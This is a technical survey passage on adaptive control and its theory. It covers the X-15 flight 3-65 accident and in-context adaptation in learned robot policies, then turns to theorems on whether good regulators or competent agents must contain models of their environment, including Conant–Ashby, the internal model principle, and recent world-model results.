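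Saturation caused a more serious problem on two earlier flights. Large commands overloaded the electronics and masked the oscillation that the system was supposed to measure. The gain rose above the limit, and the surfaces began to oscillate. Once their actuators reached maximum speed, the oscillation sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

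Even so, pilots rated the adaptive system clearly better than the conventional one for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. In 65 flights, it had only two persistent failures that affected its performance.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died on the 65th of these flights. This timeline comes from Barshi, Statler and Orr's analysis, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

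| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins; it goes too far, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:58 | He switches to direct control of the thrusters |
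| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The adaptive system enters a limit cycle, moving the control surfaces at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

While the nose drifted, ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and his control inputs suggest that he mistook one for the other. He also left the adaptive system on when he took direct control of the thrusters, although the procedure was to disengage it.

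#### How much of the blame belongs to adaptation

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, treated the X-15 accident mainly as a failure of the adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of its two tail surfaces. With the original controller, it drifted off heading, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the manoeuvre despite the same fault. They concluded that a modern design would have flown all the X-15's missions safely. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they extended this work with a controller that allows for saturated actuators.

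This conclusion depends on the assumed fault. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded flight data were unavailable, so they worked from the radio transcript. They chose the 80% loss to represent the electrical disturbance, but the timeline above includes no lasting failure of this kind in one surface. Their simulation also replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller, so it could not reproduce a misread instrument or a missed warning from the ground.

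Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) had more evidence than earlier analysts. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, they used reconstructed flight data to trace the loss of control to electrical, instrument and control failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. They argue that the decisive events came before Adams switched to direct control, whereas the official board in 1968 had concentrated on what came after. Orr and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions first appeared.

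However, they conclude that the adaptive system's limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the system. NASA's 1971 report is less specific, attributing the break-up to motions that persisted after the spin because saturation had removed damping and control.

The adaptive system may also have contributed earlier. It engaged the thrusters based on its gain, which electrical noise could lower. This could explain why the thrusters worked only intermittently during the disturbance, which Barshi and colleagues suggest may have distracted Adams from the drift.

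On this evidence, a fault in an untested experiment started the accident, and poor displays and poor monitoring let it develop. The adaptive system then made the outcome much worse because it tended to oscillate, a problem engineers already knew about. It is less certain whether Adams could have pulled out of the dive if the system had not entered a limit cycle.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only fatal one in aerospace involving a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA later used concepts from the X-15 in the adaptive control system for its Space Launch System rocket, according to the agency's retrospective *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

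### Adaptation through memory

A neural policy can adapt without changing its weights. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes between adaptation stored in a policy's context, in an external record and in the policy's neural parameters. In the first case, the policy's memory of recent observations and actions changes how it responds to the next observation.

In the earlier system x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), b is either 1.1 or −1.1, and no fixed linear policy can stabilise both cases. A nonlinear policy with memory can start with u = −x/1.1. If b is 1.1, this removes the deviation. If b is −1.1, the deviation doubles, the policy stores that b is negative, and the action u = x/1.1 removes the deviation at the next step. The policy's memory acts as an adjustable parameter within a fixed rule.

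Training across many environments can produce such a rule without anyone writing it, because a policy performs better across them if it can identify which one it is in. The second feedback loop remains, since the memory depends on past actions and shapes future ones, but it is harder to see because the design contains no equation for updating parameters.

#### Quadrotors

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate teacher policy for each by reinforcement learning. They then trained one recurrent network, with only 2,084 parameters, to imitate all the teachers. The network never receives a description of the quadrotor it is flying, so it has to infer the relevant properties from how the aircraft responds.

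A linear formula could estimate the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory, accounting for about 95% of the variation between simulated quadrotors, and the estimate improved during flight. The same network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, its tracking error in a fast figure-eight was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained specifically for that aircraft. When the researchers rested a tool on a hovering quadrotor, the policy compensated for the weight, so the quadrotor did not stay below its target height.

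On a simulated quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, more than twice the highest in training, the policy remained in control but made substantial errors in height.

#### Legged robots

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains a policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The policy is a transformer, a network that can refer back to a long record of past observations. Its memory reaches back up to 18 seconds and carries over from one attempt to the next, so the policy can use what happened before a fall. The paper tests the policy in simulation on ten robot designs not seen in training and scores each robot's progress towards its goal, where 1 means it made all the intended progress.

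| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, but given the robot's geometry | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Policy trained for the particular robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The much smaller recurrent network in *RAPTOR* adapted successfully, so the poor result here does not show that recurrent networks cannot adapt. Quadrotors differ from one another mostly in a few physical ratios, while these robots differ in their whole body plan. The training methods also differed.

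On real robots, the policy adapted to changes absent from its training. When the researchers locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. Another robot started walking when they locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they released them. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. These are individual demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues do not give success rates.

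#### Robot arms

Similar methods have been used on robot arms. The policy in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) receives a window of its own recent observations and actions. During training, the researchers sample this history from across the whole episode so that the policy cannot rely only on the most recent moments. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) includes a test in which a real arm gets three attempts at a casting task and can adjust its speed between them, so the adaptation is slower than the motion it adjusts.

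*Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) tests whether one policy can work with different low-level controllers and gains, which change how an arm responds to the same command. Adding examples of expert behaviour under the current controller raised the policy's score from 0.15 to 0.47. The policy scored 0.50 with examples concentrated on moments of contact and 0.49 with examples from whole trajectories. This difference is too small to mean much, but it fits the idea that some observations identify the dynamics far better than others.

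### Bursting and time scales in learned policies

In *RAPTOR*, which gives the clearest sign of a clash in timing, some of the real quadrotors slowly oscillated up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspected a communication delay in the velocity readings and reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying those readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They suggest that the policy relies heavily on changes in velocity to estimate how the aircraft responds to the policy's actions. If so, a delay would corrupt the adaptation as well as the control, much as the unmodelled lag does in Rohrs' example.

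But delay can also make a fixed policy oscillate, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Adding the same delay to the teachers, which have no memory, could do so. If the teachers stayed steady under delays that made the adaptive policy oscillate, the adaptation would be the likely cause.

There is less evidence on bursting. Eschmann and colleagues often flew for several minutes, until the battery was empty, and noticed no deterioration, even though the training sequences lasted only five seconds. That is some evidence against rapid drift. However, neither they nor Liu and colleagues report a test designed to detect bursting, such as a long quiet period followed by a sudden demand, so their results don't establish whether it occurs.

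A classical estimator that adds up corrections can drift indefinitely, whereas a policy with limited memory, such as LocoFormer with its 18 seconds, might forget what it has learned. In the example with b = −1.1, a policy that went back to its first guess after every quiet period would double each new disturbance before removing it. A robot that had learned to walk with a locked knee might have to learn again after standing still for longer than its memory lasts. Researchers could test this by locking a knee, letting the robot adapt, making it stand for 30 seconds and then commanding it to walk.

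The speed of environmental change needs a separate test. In *RAPTOR*'s training, each quadrotor's physical properties stayed constant throughout an episode. Liu and colleagues disturbed their robots during training, but each real-world demonstration involved only one or two abrupt changes. Switching a load on and off at different rates would show whether, at some rates, the policy is always adapting to the previous condition, and whether it then does worse than a fixed policy.

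## Whether a good controller must contain a model

An adaptive policy that estimates its environment's parameters carries an explicit model of that environment. The steam-engine governor makes no such estimates, and many learned policies have no part designed as a model. Several theorems nonetheless appear to show that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but they define "model" in different ways, including one under which a doorstop has a model.

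### The dispute over the governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that minds might work without representations. He took a representation to be a state of a system that stands in for something else and so lets the system behave appropriately towards it. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He pointed out that people explain the governor without ever mentioning representations, and that two quantities can correlate without one representing the other. In his view the angle does not even correlate properly with the speed, because it lags behind whenever the speed is changing. His main reason was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle to describe as representation.

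The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), agreed that a representation is a state that stands in for something, but added that a process must use that state. In the governor, the arm angle stands in for the engine's speed, and the linkage that moves the valve uses the angle. The speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form that the linkage could use. Bechtel agreed that correlation alone does not make the angle a representation, but argued that correlation combined with this use does. He thought the angle could represent the speed despite lagging behind it, because representations can be wrong. A radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation. He also saw no reason why a state could not stand for something that it helps to change.

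At the stability limit of Vyshnegradsky's engine, the sleeve lags a quarter of a cycle behind the speed, so the correlation between the two over a full swing is exactly zero. Bechtel could call this a misrepresentation, but the stability calculation is the same whether or not it is one.

Even if the arm angle stands for the current speed, as Bechtel claims, the governor need not contain a model of how the engine responds to steam.

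### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued for something much stronger. They wanted to show that building a model is compulsory for anyone designing a regulator, and that the brain must therefore model its surroundings. Their theorem rests on five premises:

1. An event s occurs in the system, with fixed probabilities p(s).
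2. The regulator responds with an event r, according to probabilities p(r|s) that the designer may choose freely.
3. Together, r and s determine the outcome, z = ψ(r, s).
4. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcome, H = −Σ p(z)·log₂ p(z), is as low as possible.
5. Among equally successful regulators, the simplest is one that makes no random choices.

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The proof first shows that under an optimal regulator, the system event determines the outcome. Suppose that two system events are equally likely. The first always leads to outcome A, while for the second the regulator chooses with equal probability between a response that gives A and one that gives B. A then has probability 0.75, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that gives A, the entropy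 drops to zero. The same reasoning applies in general because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy.

An optimal regulator could otherwise choose at random between responses that give the same outcome, but premise 5 rules this out. The regulator then has one response to each system event, so r = h(s) for some function h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping h".

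This is a very weak sense of "model". The paper's abstract describes an isomorphism, which usually means a one-to-one match, but the proof gives only a function, which can send every event to the same response. For example, suppose a heater is powerful enough to hold a room at its safety cut-off of 40°C in any weather. A regulator that never turns it off always produces the same temperature, so the entropy is zero. The regulator meets every premise and so counts as a model of the weather, although its actions reveal nothing about it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) notes this loophole and concludes that the theorem, on its own, tells us little about models. It also repeats an earlier writer's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. The temperature has low entropy, but the thermostat is useless in a home.

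Premise 2 raises a different problem, because it lets the regulator respond separately to every system event. A governor can't do this, since it observes only the speed, and different loads can produce the same speed. Conant and Ashby preferred regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance before it produces an error. Their example is a cow in an icy wind, whose skin senses the cold so early that its brain temperature rises without falling first. They thought the theorem also covered regulators that react to errors, but the proof assumes the regulator can respond separately to every event, which such regulators may not be able to do.

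Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an equally successful but needlessly complicated regulator need not be a model in their sense. They also noted that if the probabilities p(s) drift slowly, the best function h may change, so the regulator may need to change too.

### Wentworth's repair

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) first changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility and lets the regulator see only some data X about the system. The simplest optimal regulator's actions are then a function of its belief state, the probability distribution over the system's states given X. This still does not prove that the regulator computes beliefs, because a direct connection from sensor to switch could produce the same actions.

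To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth split the information into two rounds. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M and discards the rest. Later it sees Y, which sets the task, and it has to choose its action from M and Y alone. He showed that M must be equivalent to the belief state under four conditions:

- The regulator always makes the best possible decision.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store the earlier part.
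- The regulator stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different belief states, at least one task has different best actions.

For example, suppose a robot inspects a floor and later receives a parcel to carry across it. It should run if the chance of ice is below a threshold that depends on how fragile the parcel is, and walk otherwise. If every parcel has a threshold of 10%, one bit of memory is enough. If some have a threshold of 10% and others of 40%, the memory has to distinguish three ranges. If the threshold can take any value, any two different chances of ice require different actions for some parcel, so the memory has to record the exact chance. It cannot also record the colour of the floor, because storage is limited to what the decisions need.

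The third condition acts as an information bottleneck. Without it, the robot could store its whole recording of the floor, which would contain the same information but nothing resembling a belief. The theorem does not specify how the memory encodes the belief state. It also does not address stability in a closed loop, because the robot makes only one decision and its action never affects a later observation.

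### The internal model principle

In 1976, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham proved the internal model principle for closed loops. An internal model here is a part of the policy whose dynamics reproduce those of the environment or of a disturbance. Ruffini (2025) summarises the principle's conditions in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. The environment is linear, with fixed coefficients and finitely many state variables, and the policy can stabilise it using what it observes. The disturbances and commands come from a separate linear system that the policy cannot influence, and they neither grow nor die out. The policy must bring the error to exactly zero for every signal the separate system can produce, and must still do so if the environment's coefficients change slightly. Any policy that meets these conditions contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the signals.

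The simplest example is

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d,

where d is an unknown constant push. Under the policy u = −k·x, with k between 0 and 2, the deviation settles where the correction balances the push, at x = d/k. With k = 0.5 and d = 1, this offset is 2. A larger k reduces the offset, but stability keeps it above d/2.

To remove the offset, add a memory that sums past deviations, called an integrator:

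h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t), u(t) = −k·x(t) − g·h(t).

The memory stops changing only when x is zero, so at any resting point, x = 0 and h = d/g. The term −g·h then equals −d and cancels the push. The loop is stable if g is between 0 and k, and k is less than 2 + g/2. With k = 0.5, g = 0.1 and d = 1, starting from zero, the deviation peaks at 1.65 after three steps and falls to 0.23 after ten.

A designer who expects d = 1 could instead build in a constant action of −1. The table shows where x settles under each policy with k = 0.5.

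| Policy | d = 1, as expected | Actions 10% weaker than expected | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x | 2 | 2.22 | 4 |
| u = −0.5x − 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 2 |
| u = −0.5x − 0.1h | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The built-in constant works only if the push and the environment are exactly as expected. This is why the principle requires the policy to handle both a whole class of signals and small changes in the environment.

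In this example, the policy needs memory to hold x at zero. The action has to equal −d, but once x is zero, the observation is the same for every d. A policy without memory would therefore take the same action every time and could cancel only one value of d. The memory has to stay at a different value for each d without further information from the observations. It then follows h(t+1) = h(t) when x = 0, just as the push follows d(t+1) = d(t). If the push were a sine wave of known frequency, the memory would have to keep oscillating at that frequency while the observation stayed at zero.

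The controller's model has to match the type of disturbance. If the disturbance grows by 0.01 at every step, the output of an integrator with gain g = 0.1 has to grow at the same rate, which requires x to settle at 0.1. A second integrator can remove this offset.

The policy needs a model of the disturbance but not of the rest of the environment. The gains k and g must suit the environment, but many values work. Ruffini notes that, for nonlinear environments, the theory needs extra conditions and usually guarantees regulation only within a limited region.

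By this principle, Watt's governor has no internal model of a constant load, even if Bechtel is right that its arm angle represents speed. It has no integrator, so its speed droops when the load rises. Jenkin's governor does have such a model. But an internal model does not guarantee stability. The droop-free version of Vyshnegradsky's governor has one, because its sleeve acts as an integrator, yet it is never stable.

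### Three restatements from 2025

#### Models as simplified copies

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examined a more abstract version of the principle, due to Hepburn and Wonham, that does not depend on linear equations. They define a model as a simplified copy. If F updates the larger system and G updates the smaller one, a model is a function μ from the states of the first onto those of the second such that

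μ(F(s)) = G(μ(s)).

In other words, simplifying a state and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then simplifying.

Hepburn and Wonham assume that the disturbance evolves independently of the policy, and that from any starting state the whole system eventually reaches its target and stays there. They also assume that after that, the policy's memory evolves without depending on observations. It follows that the memory is a model of the whole settled system, including the policy itself. To conclude that the memory models the disturbance, they need a further assumption, that each state of the disturbance occurs with exactly one state of the settled system. Baltieri and colleagues find this further assumption hard to justify. They also consider the assumption about observations strong, because a policy that has to keep a noisy system within a margin must keep reacting to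 what it observes.

The integrator with k = 2 and g = 1 meets all these assumptions. From any starting state, it reaches x = 0 and h = d within two steps, and afterwards the memory remains an exact copy of the push.

The Bayesian reading treats each memory state as a belief that the world is in one of the states that μ maps to it. Baltieri and colleagues proved that these beliefs change consistently with a form of Bayesian filtering that tracks which states are possible without assigning them probabilities. In the example, h = 3 corresponds to the belief that d = 3. Observations play no real part in this filtering. The integrator learns d in its first two steps, before it reaches the target. The theorem covers only the steps after it reaches the target.

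The definition also allows empty models. If the environment absorbs every disturbance on its own, a policy with a single memory state can satisfy the assumptions, and μ then maps every state of the world to that one state.

#### Models as beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes far fewer assumptions. Its theorem applies to deterministic systems in discrete time and does not require the policy to observe its whole environment. A policy is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable joint states that the closed loop never leaves once inside it.

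A policy has a model, in the sense used here, if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it. The observer assigns to each of the policy's internal states a set of environment states that the policy "believes" possible. These beliefs are consistent if, after each action and observation, the new set includes every environment state that could have followed from the old one. Virgo and colleagues proved that a policy is a good regulator if and only if, with the true environment as its model, an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it that always imply its goal is met.

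The proof mostly consists of translating the set of joint states that the loop never leaves into beliefs. The belief attached to each internal state is the set of environment states paired with it there. For example, suppose the policy is u = −0.5x, d lies between −1 and 1, and any x between −3 and 3 is acceptable. If x starts between −2 and 2, it stays there, since the next deviation is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Because the policy has no memory, it always has the same true belief, that x is between −2 and 2 and d is between −1 and 1.

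Virgo and colleagues accept that such models can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open and has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute one permanent belief to it, unlike a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Because models can be this trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designing a regulator must start with building a model. In the integrator example, if the acceptable states are those with x = 0, the beliefs are more informative than the doorstop's because each memory state corresponds to a different value of d.

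#### Models as shared information

Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs and measures complexity by the length K of the shortest program that produces something. The regulator contains a model of the world if the two share information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0.

For Ruffini, regulation succeeds if the world's output is simpler with the regulator on than with it off, and Δ is the difference in complexity. When regulation succeeds, a description of the regulator shortens the description of the world. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, so it keeps cycling around its target and fails the internal model principle's test. Ruffini still counts it as a regulator with a model, because its rule reflects facts about the world, such as the fact that heating raises the temperature.

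He gives every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length. For any particular pair of world and regulator that explains the observed output, he proves that

probability of the pair ≤ C·2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. A pair that shares little information is therefore an unlikely explanation of a large improvement.

Ruffini also concludes that the shared information is probably close to Δ or above it, and that the probability of its being k bits short falls as 2⁻ᵏ. This does not follow, because the bound applies to one pair at a time. A regulator that always takes the same action is again an exception. Suppose a machine prints an unpredictable string of b bits unless someone holds down a switch, which makes it print only zeros. A regulator that always holds the switch down makes Δ about equal to b but shares almost no information with the machine. Each possible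 string gives a pair with a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵇ, as the bound allows. But there are 2ᵇ such pairs, so their combined share of the probability among explanations with the same Δ does not shrink as Δ grows.

The measure is also difficult to apply because no algorithm can compute K in general. Ruffini suggests using the length of a compressed file as an upper bound on K, but the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true Δ.

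### Which tasks require a model

These results do not support the claim that every good regulator must be a model of its system, unless something that carries no information counts as a model. Whether a policy needs an informative model depends on its task.

A controller may not need a model to keep a deviation within a margin. In the example from Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the policy u = −0.5x keeps x between −2 and 2 even if the push varies unpredictably between −1 and 1. This policy has no memory, so it cannot store anything about the push.

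To completely remove an unknown, lasting disturbance, a policy that observes only the error must contain a model of that disturbance, meaning something carried from one step to the next that reproduces it. Of the claims that a closed-loop controller needs a model, this is the best supported. In the constant-push example, it also applies to neural policies, because the argument does not depend on how the policy computes its actions. An experimenter can test for such a memory by applying a steady push and checking whether the error returns to zero. Similarly, the quadrotor policy in *RAPTOR* returned to its target height with a tool resting on the aircraft. If it removed the error completely, something it carried between steps must have differed with and without the tool.

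Under Wentworth's conditions, a memory that stores information for a wide range of later tasks has to hold a different kind of model, a belief state. It may have to hold one even if the system never changes.

Both arguments depend on perfect performance, either zero error or the best possible decision on every task. Training rarely achieves either, and a policy that leaves a small offset may earn almost as much reward as one that leaves none. Regret-based theorems address how much a policy's memory must hold when the policy is only close to optimal.

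## What competence forces an agent's memory to hold

Newer theorems assume low regret on many tasks, instead of perfect performance, and show what information a policy needs to perform that well. They need many tasks because a fixed rule can succeed at one by luck, like the regulator that never turns off its heater. A policy that does well on many tasks with different right answers has to use information that distinguishes those tasks and situations. These theorems mostly measure regret as the fraction by which a policy falls short of the best policy's success rate. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and another succeeds 72% of the time, the second has a regret of 0.1.

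### Reading a transition model from a policy's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, which the agent observes exactly. The probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, which rules out irreversible accidents, such as a fall from which a robot cannot get up.

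The simplest goals are to reach certain states, or to take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Other goals combine these in sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or as alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. The depth of a goal is the number of stages in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is deterministic and chooses actions based on the goal and the history so far. Its regret must be at most δ on every goal up to a given depth.

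Such a policy's choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose that a robot can push a sticking door, which opens with probability p and closes again afterwards. An experimenter sets the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- ring a bell first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- flash a light first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

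The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. If p = 0.3, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so the best policy flashes the light when k is 2 or less and rings the bell when k is 3 or more. An experimenter who does not know p can estimate it without having the robot touch the door. They raise k from 0 to 10, record the robot's first action each time, and divide the value of k at which that action changes by the number of pushes, which gives 3/10.

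A policy with some regret may switch at a slightly different value. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. Goals with more pushes reduce the error. With N pushes, which corresponds to a depth of 2N + 1, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 pushes, the error is at most 0.048. With δ = 0.9, it is at most 0.014 after 10,000 pushes. So even an agent that achieves very long goals only a tenth as often as the best policy must contain an accurate estimate of p. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete transition model.

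The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, it stays shut for 100 pushes in a row about 90% of the time. The best policy therefore chooses "at most 0", which makes the estimate zero. An agent can satisfy the theorem without containing any information about rare failures.

### Why one-step goals reveal no probabilities

A robot that only ever has to open the door at the next step needs to know only whether pushing works better than pulling, because success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 lead to the same choice as 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot bound any individual transition probability from a policy for one-step goals, even a perfect one. Their proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The longer door goals reveal p because each value of k sets a different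 threshold to compare it with.

### How much the transition-model result establishes

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Depth setting for the test goals | After 500 steps of learning | After 10,000 steps |
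|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals improved accuracy until the agent's lack of experience limited it. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still worked because their average regret was low.

However, these agents had explicit models, since they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment shows that an experimenter can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. It does not test whether a policy trained without a model acquires one, which matters for the paper's conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents.

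Another doubt is that the goals have no deadline, as Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. After the first action, an agent can wander at random until it happens to take the required action in the required state. The only skill it needs is working out which alternative is more likely. Being competent at these goals therefore takes little more than knowing p, so it is unsurprising that p can be recovered. An agent that is good at every goal up to the stated depth must be good at these too, but a robot trained on ordinary tasks may never face anything like them.

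Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the policy must choose between two goals: the door opens on the next push, or it stays shut for n pushes in a row. If the door opens with probability p = 0.3 on each push, the best policy chooses "stays shut" at n = 3, because 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 is greater than 0.3, and "opens" at n = 4, because 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 is less than 0.3. These two choices are enough to place p between 0.276 and 0.318.

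The same paper extends the theorem to randomized policies, if δ is below 0.5, and to agents that cannot observe the whole state. For these agents, the goals must still refer to the true states. If the goals refer only to observations and every state looks the same, the best policies do not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from those policies.

### Bets and average regret

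*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on worst-case regret with a limit on average regret, which suits a policy that is good at most tasks and very bad at a few. The paper also allows the policy to choose at random.

The proofs reduce each task to a bet. Suppose that one of two bets wins with probability 0.5 + m and the other with probability 0.5 − m, where m is the margin. A policy that picks the worse bet with probability w gives up 2m·w of its chance of winning. Dividing by the best possible chance, 0.5 + m, gives the regret:

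δ = w·4m/(1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25 and a regret of 0.05, w is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, so the policy can choose the wrong bet at most 7.5% of the time. When the margin is small, the same regret allows many more wrong bets. At m = 0.01, a policy that always chooses the wrong bet has a regret of only 0.04.

Averaging regret over many bets gives a weaker limit. If half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25 and the regret over all of them averages 0.05, the policy chooses wrongly on at most 15% of the high-margin bets, on average.

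Applied to goals like those with the door, this reasoning again recovers a transition model. If we count only bets with a margin of at least 0.25, the average error over all transitions is at most

1.73/√N + 1.5·(average regret),

plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. With an average regret of 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, the first two terms add up to about 0.09. More attempts would barely reduce this, whereas the bound from Richens and colleagues shrinks towards zero. The difference is the price of using an average, since an agent can have an average regret of 0.05 while knowing nothing about 5% of the transitions.

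### Memory when observations are incomplete

Nayebi also covers agents that have to remember what they can no longer observe. These agents bet on whether a particular observation will follow a specified sequence of actions.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a floor that looks the same whether or not it is icy. When the robot brakes, it slides with probability 0.75 if its wheels slipped earlier and 0.25 if they didn't. A policy whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after both. Its two probabilities of betting wrongly therefore sum to 1, and its regret averages at least 1/3 over the two histories. A policy with lower regret must have stored some information about whether the wheels slipped.

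The general theorem considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation. If a policy's regret averages 0.05 over the pairs and bets, then at most 15% of the pair-and-bet combinations can have identical memories for both histories but opposite best bets, with a margin of 0.25 or more.

The robot need not store the probability of sliding. The best bet is the same whether that probability is 0.75 or 0.95, and Nayebi proves that even a perfect record of such bets does not in general determine the probabilities. To recover them, an experimenter can offer a choice between betting on the slide and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. A good policy switches to the lottery once the chance of winning it exceeds the probability of sliding. With K lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most twice the average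 regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

### When hidden regimes demand different actions

The result closest to the problem of changing environments is in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026). The agent faces one of several regimes, each with its own dynamics. The regime stays fixed for an episode, and the agent is not told which one it is in. Its actions depend on its current goal and its memory, which summarises everything it has observed so far, including the current state.

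Suppose two regimes require different actions in the same state, for the same goal. In the earlier system x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), for example, the action that removes a deviation when b = 1.1 doubles it when b = −1.1. The theorem shows that a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between the regimes when the agent reaches that state. The difference is measured by total-variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

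The bound depends on five quantities:

- ε, the most by which the agent's value (its expected discounted reward) falls short of the best possible in either regime
- ρ, the least probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches the critical state
- t, the step at which it arrives
- γ, the discount factor
- g, the value gap, meaning how much worse every wrong action is than every right one in that state

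A wrong action in the critical state costs at least g, which discounting reduces to γᵗ·g from the viewpoint of the start. The agent's total shortfall is at most ε, so once it reaches the critical state it chooses a wrong action with probability at most

η = ε/(ρ·γᵗ·g).

If the shortfall is 0.01, arrival at step 1 is certain, the discount factor is 0.5 and the value gap is 0.2, then η is 0.01/(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.1. The agent therefore takes an action suited to regime 1 at least 90% of the time in regime 1 and at most 10% of the time in regime 2, where those actions are wrong. The state and the goal are the same in both regimes, so only the memory can account for the difference. The two distributions of memory contents must therefore be at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 apart. If the regimes are equally likely, someone who saw only the memory could identify the regime at least 90% of the time.

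In general, the distance is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one η for each regime. Under heavy discounting, the bound weakens quickly if the critical state comes later:

| Step of arrival in both regimes | Greatest chance of a wrong action | Least distance between memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
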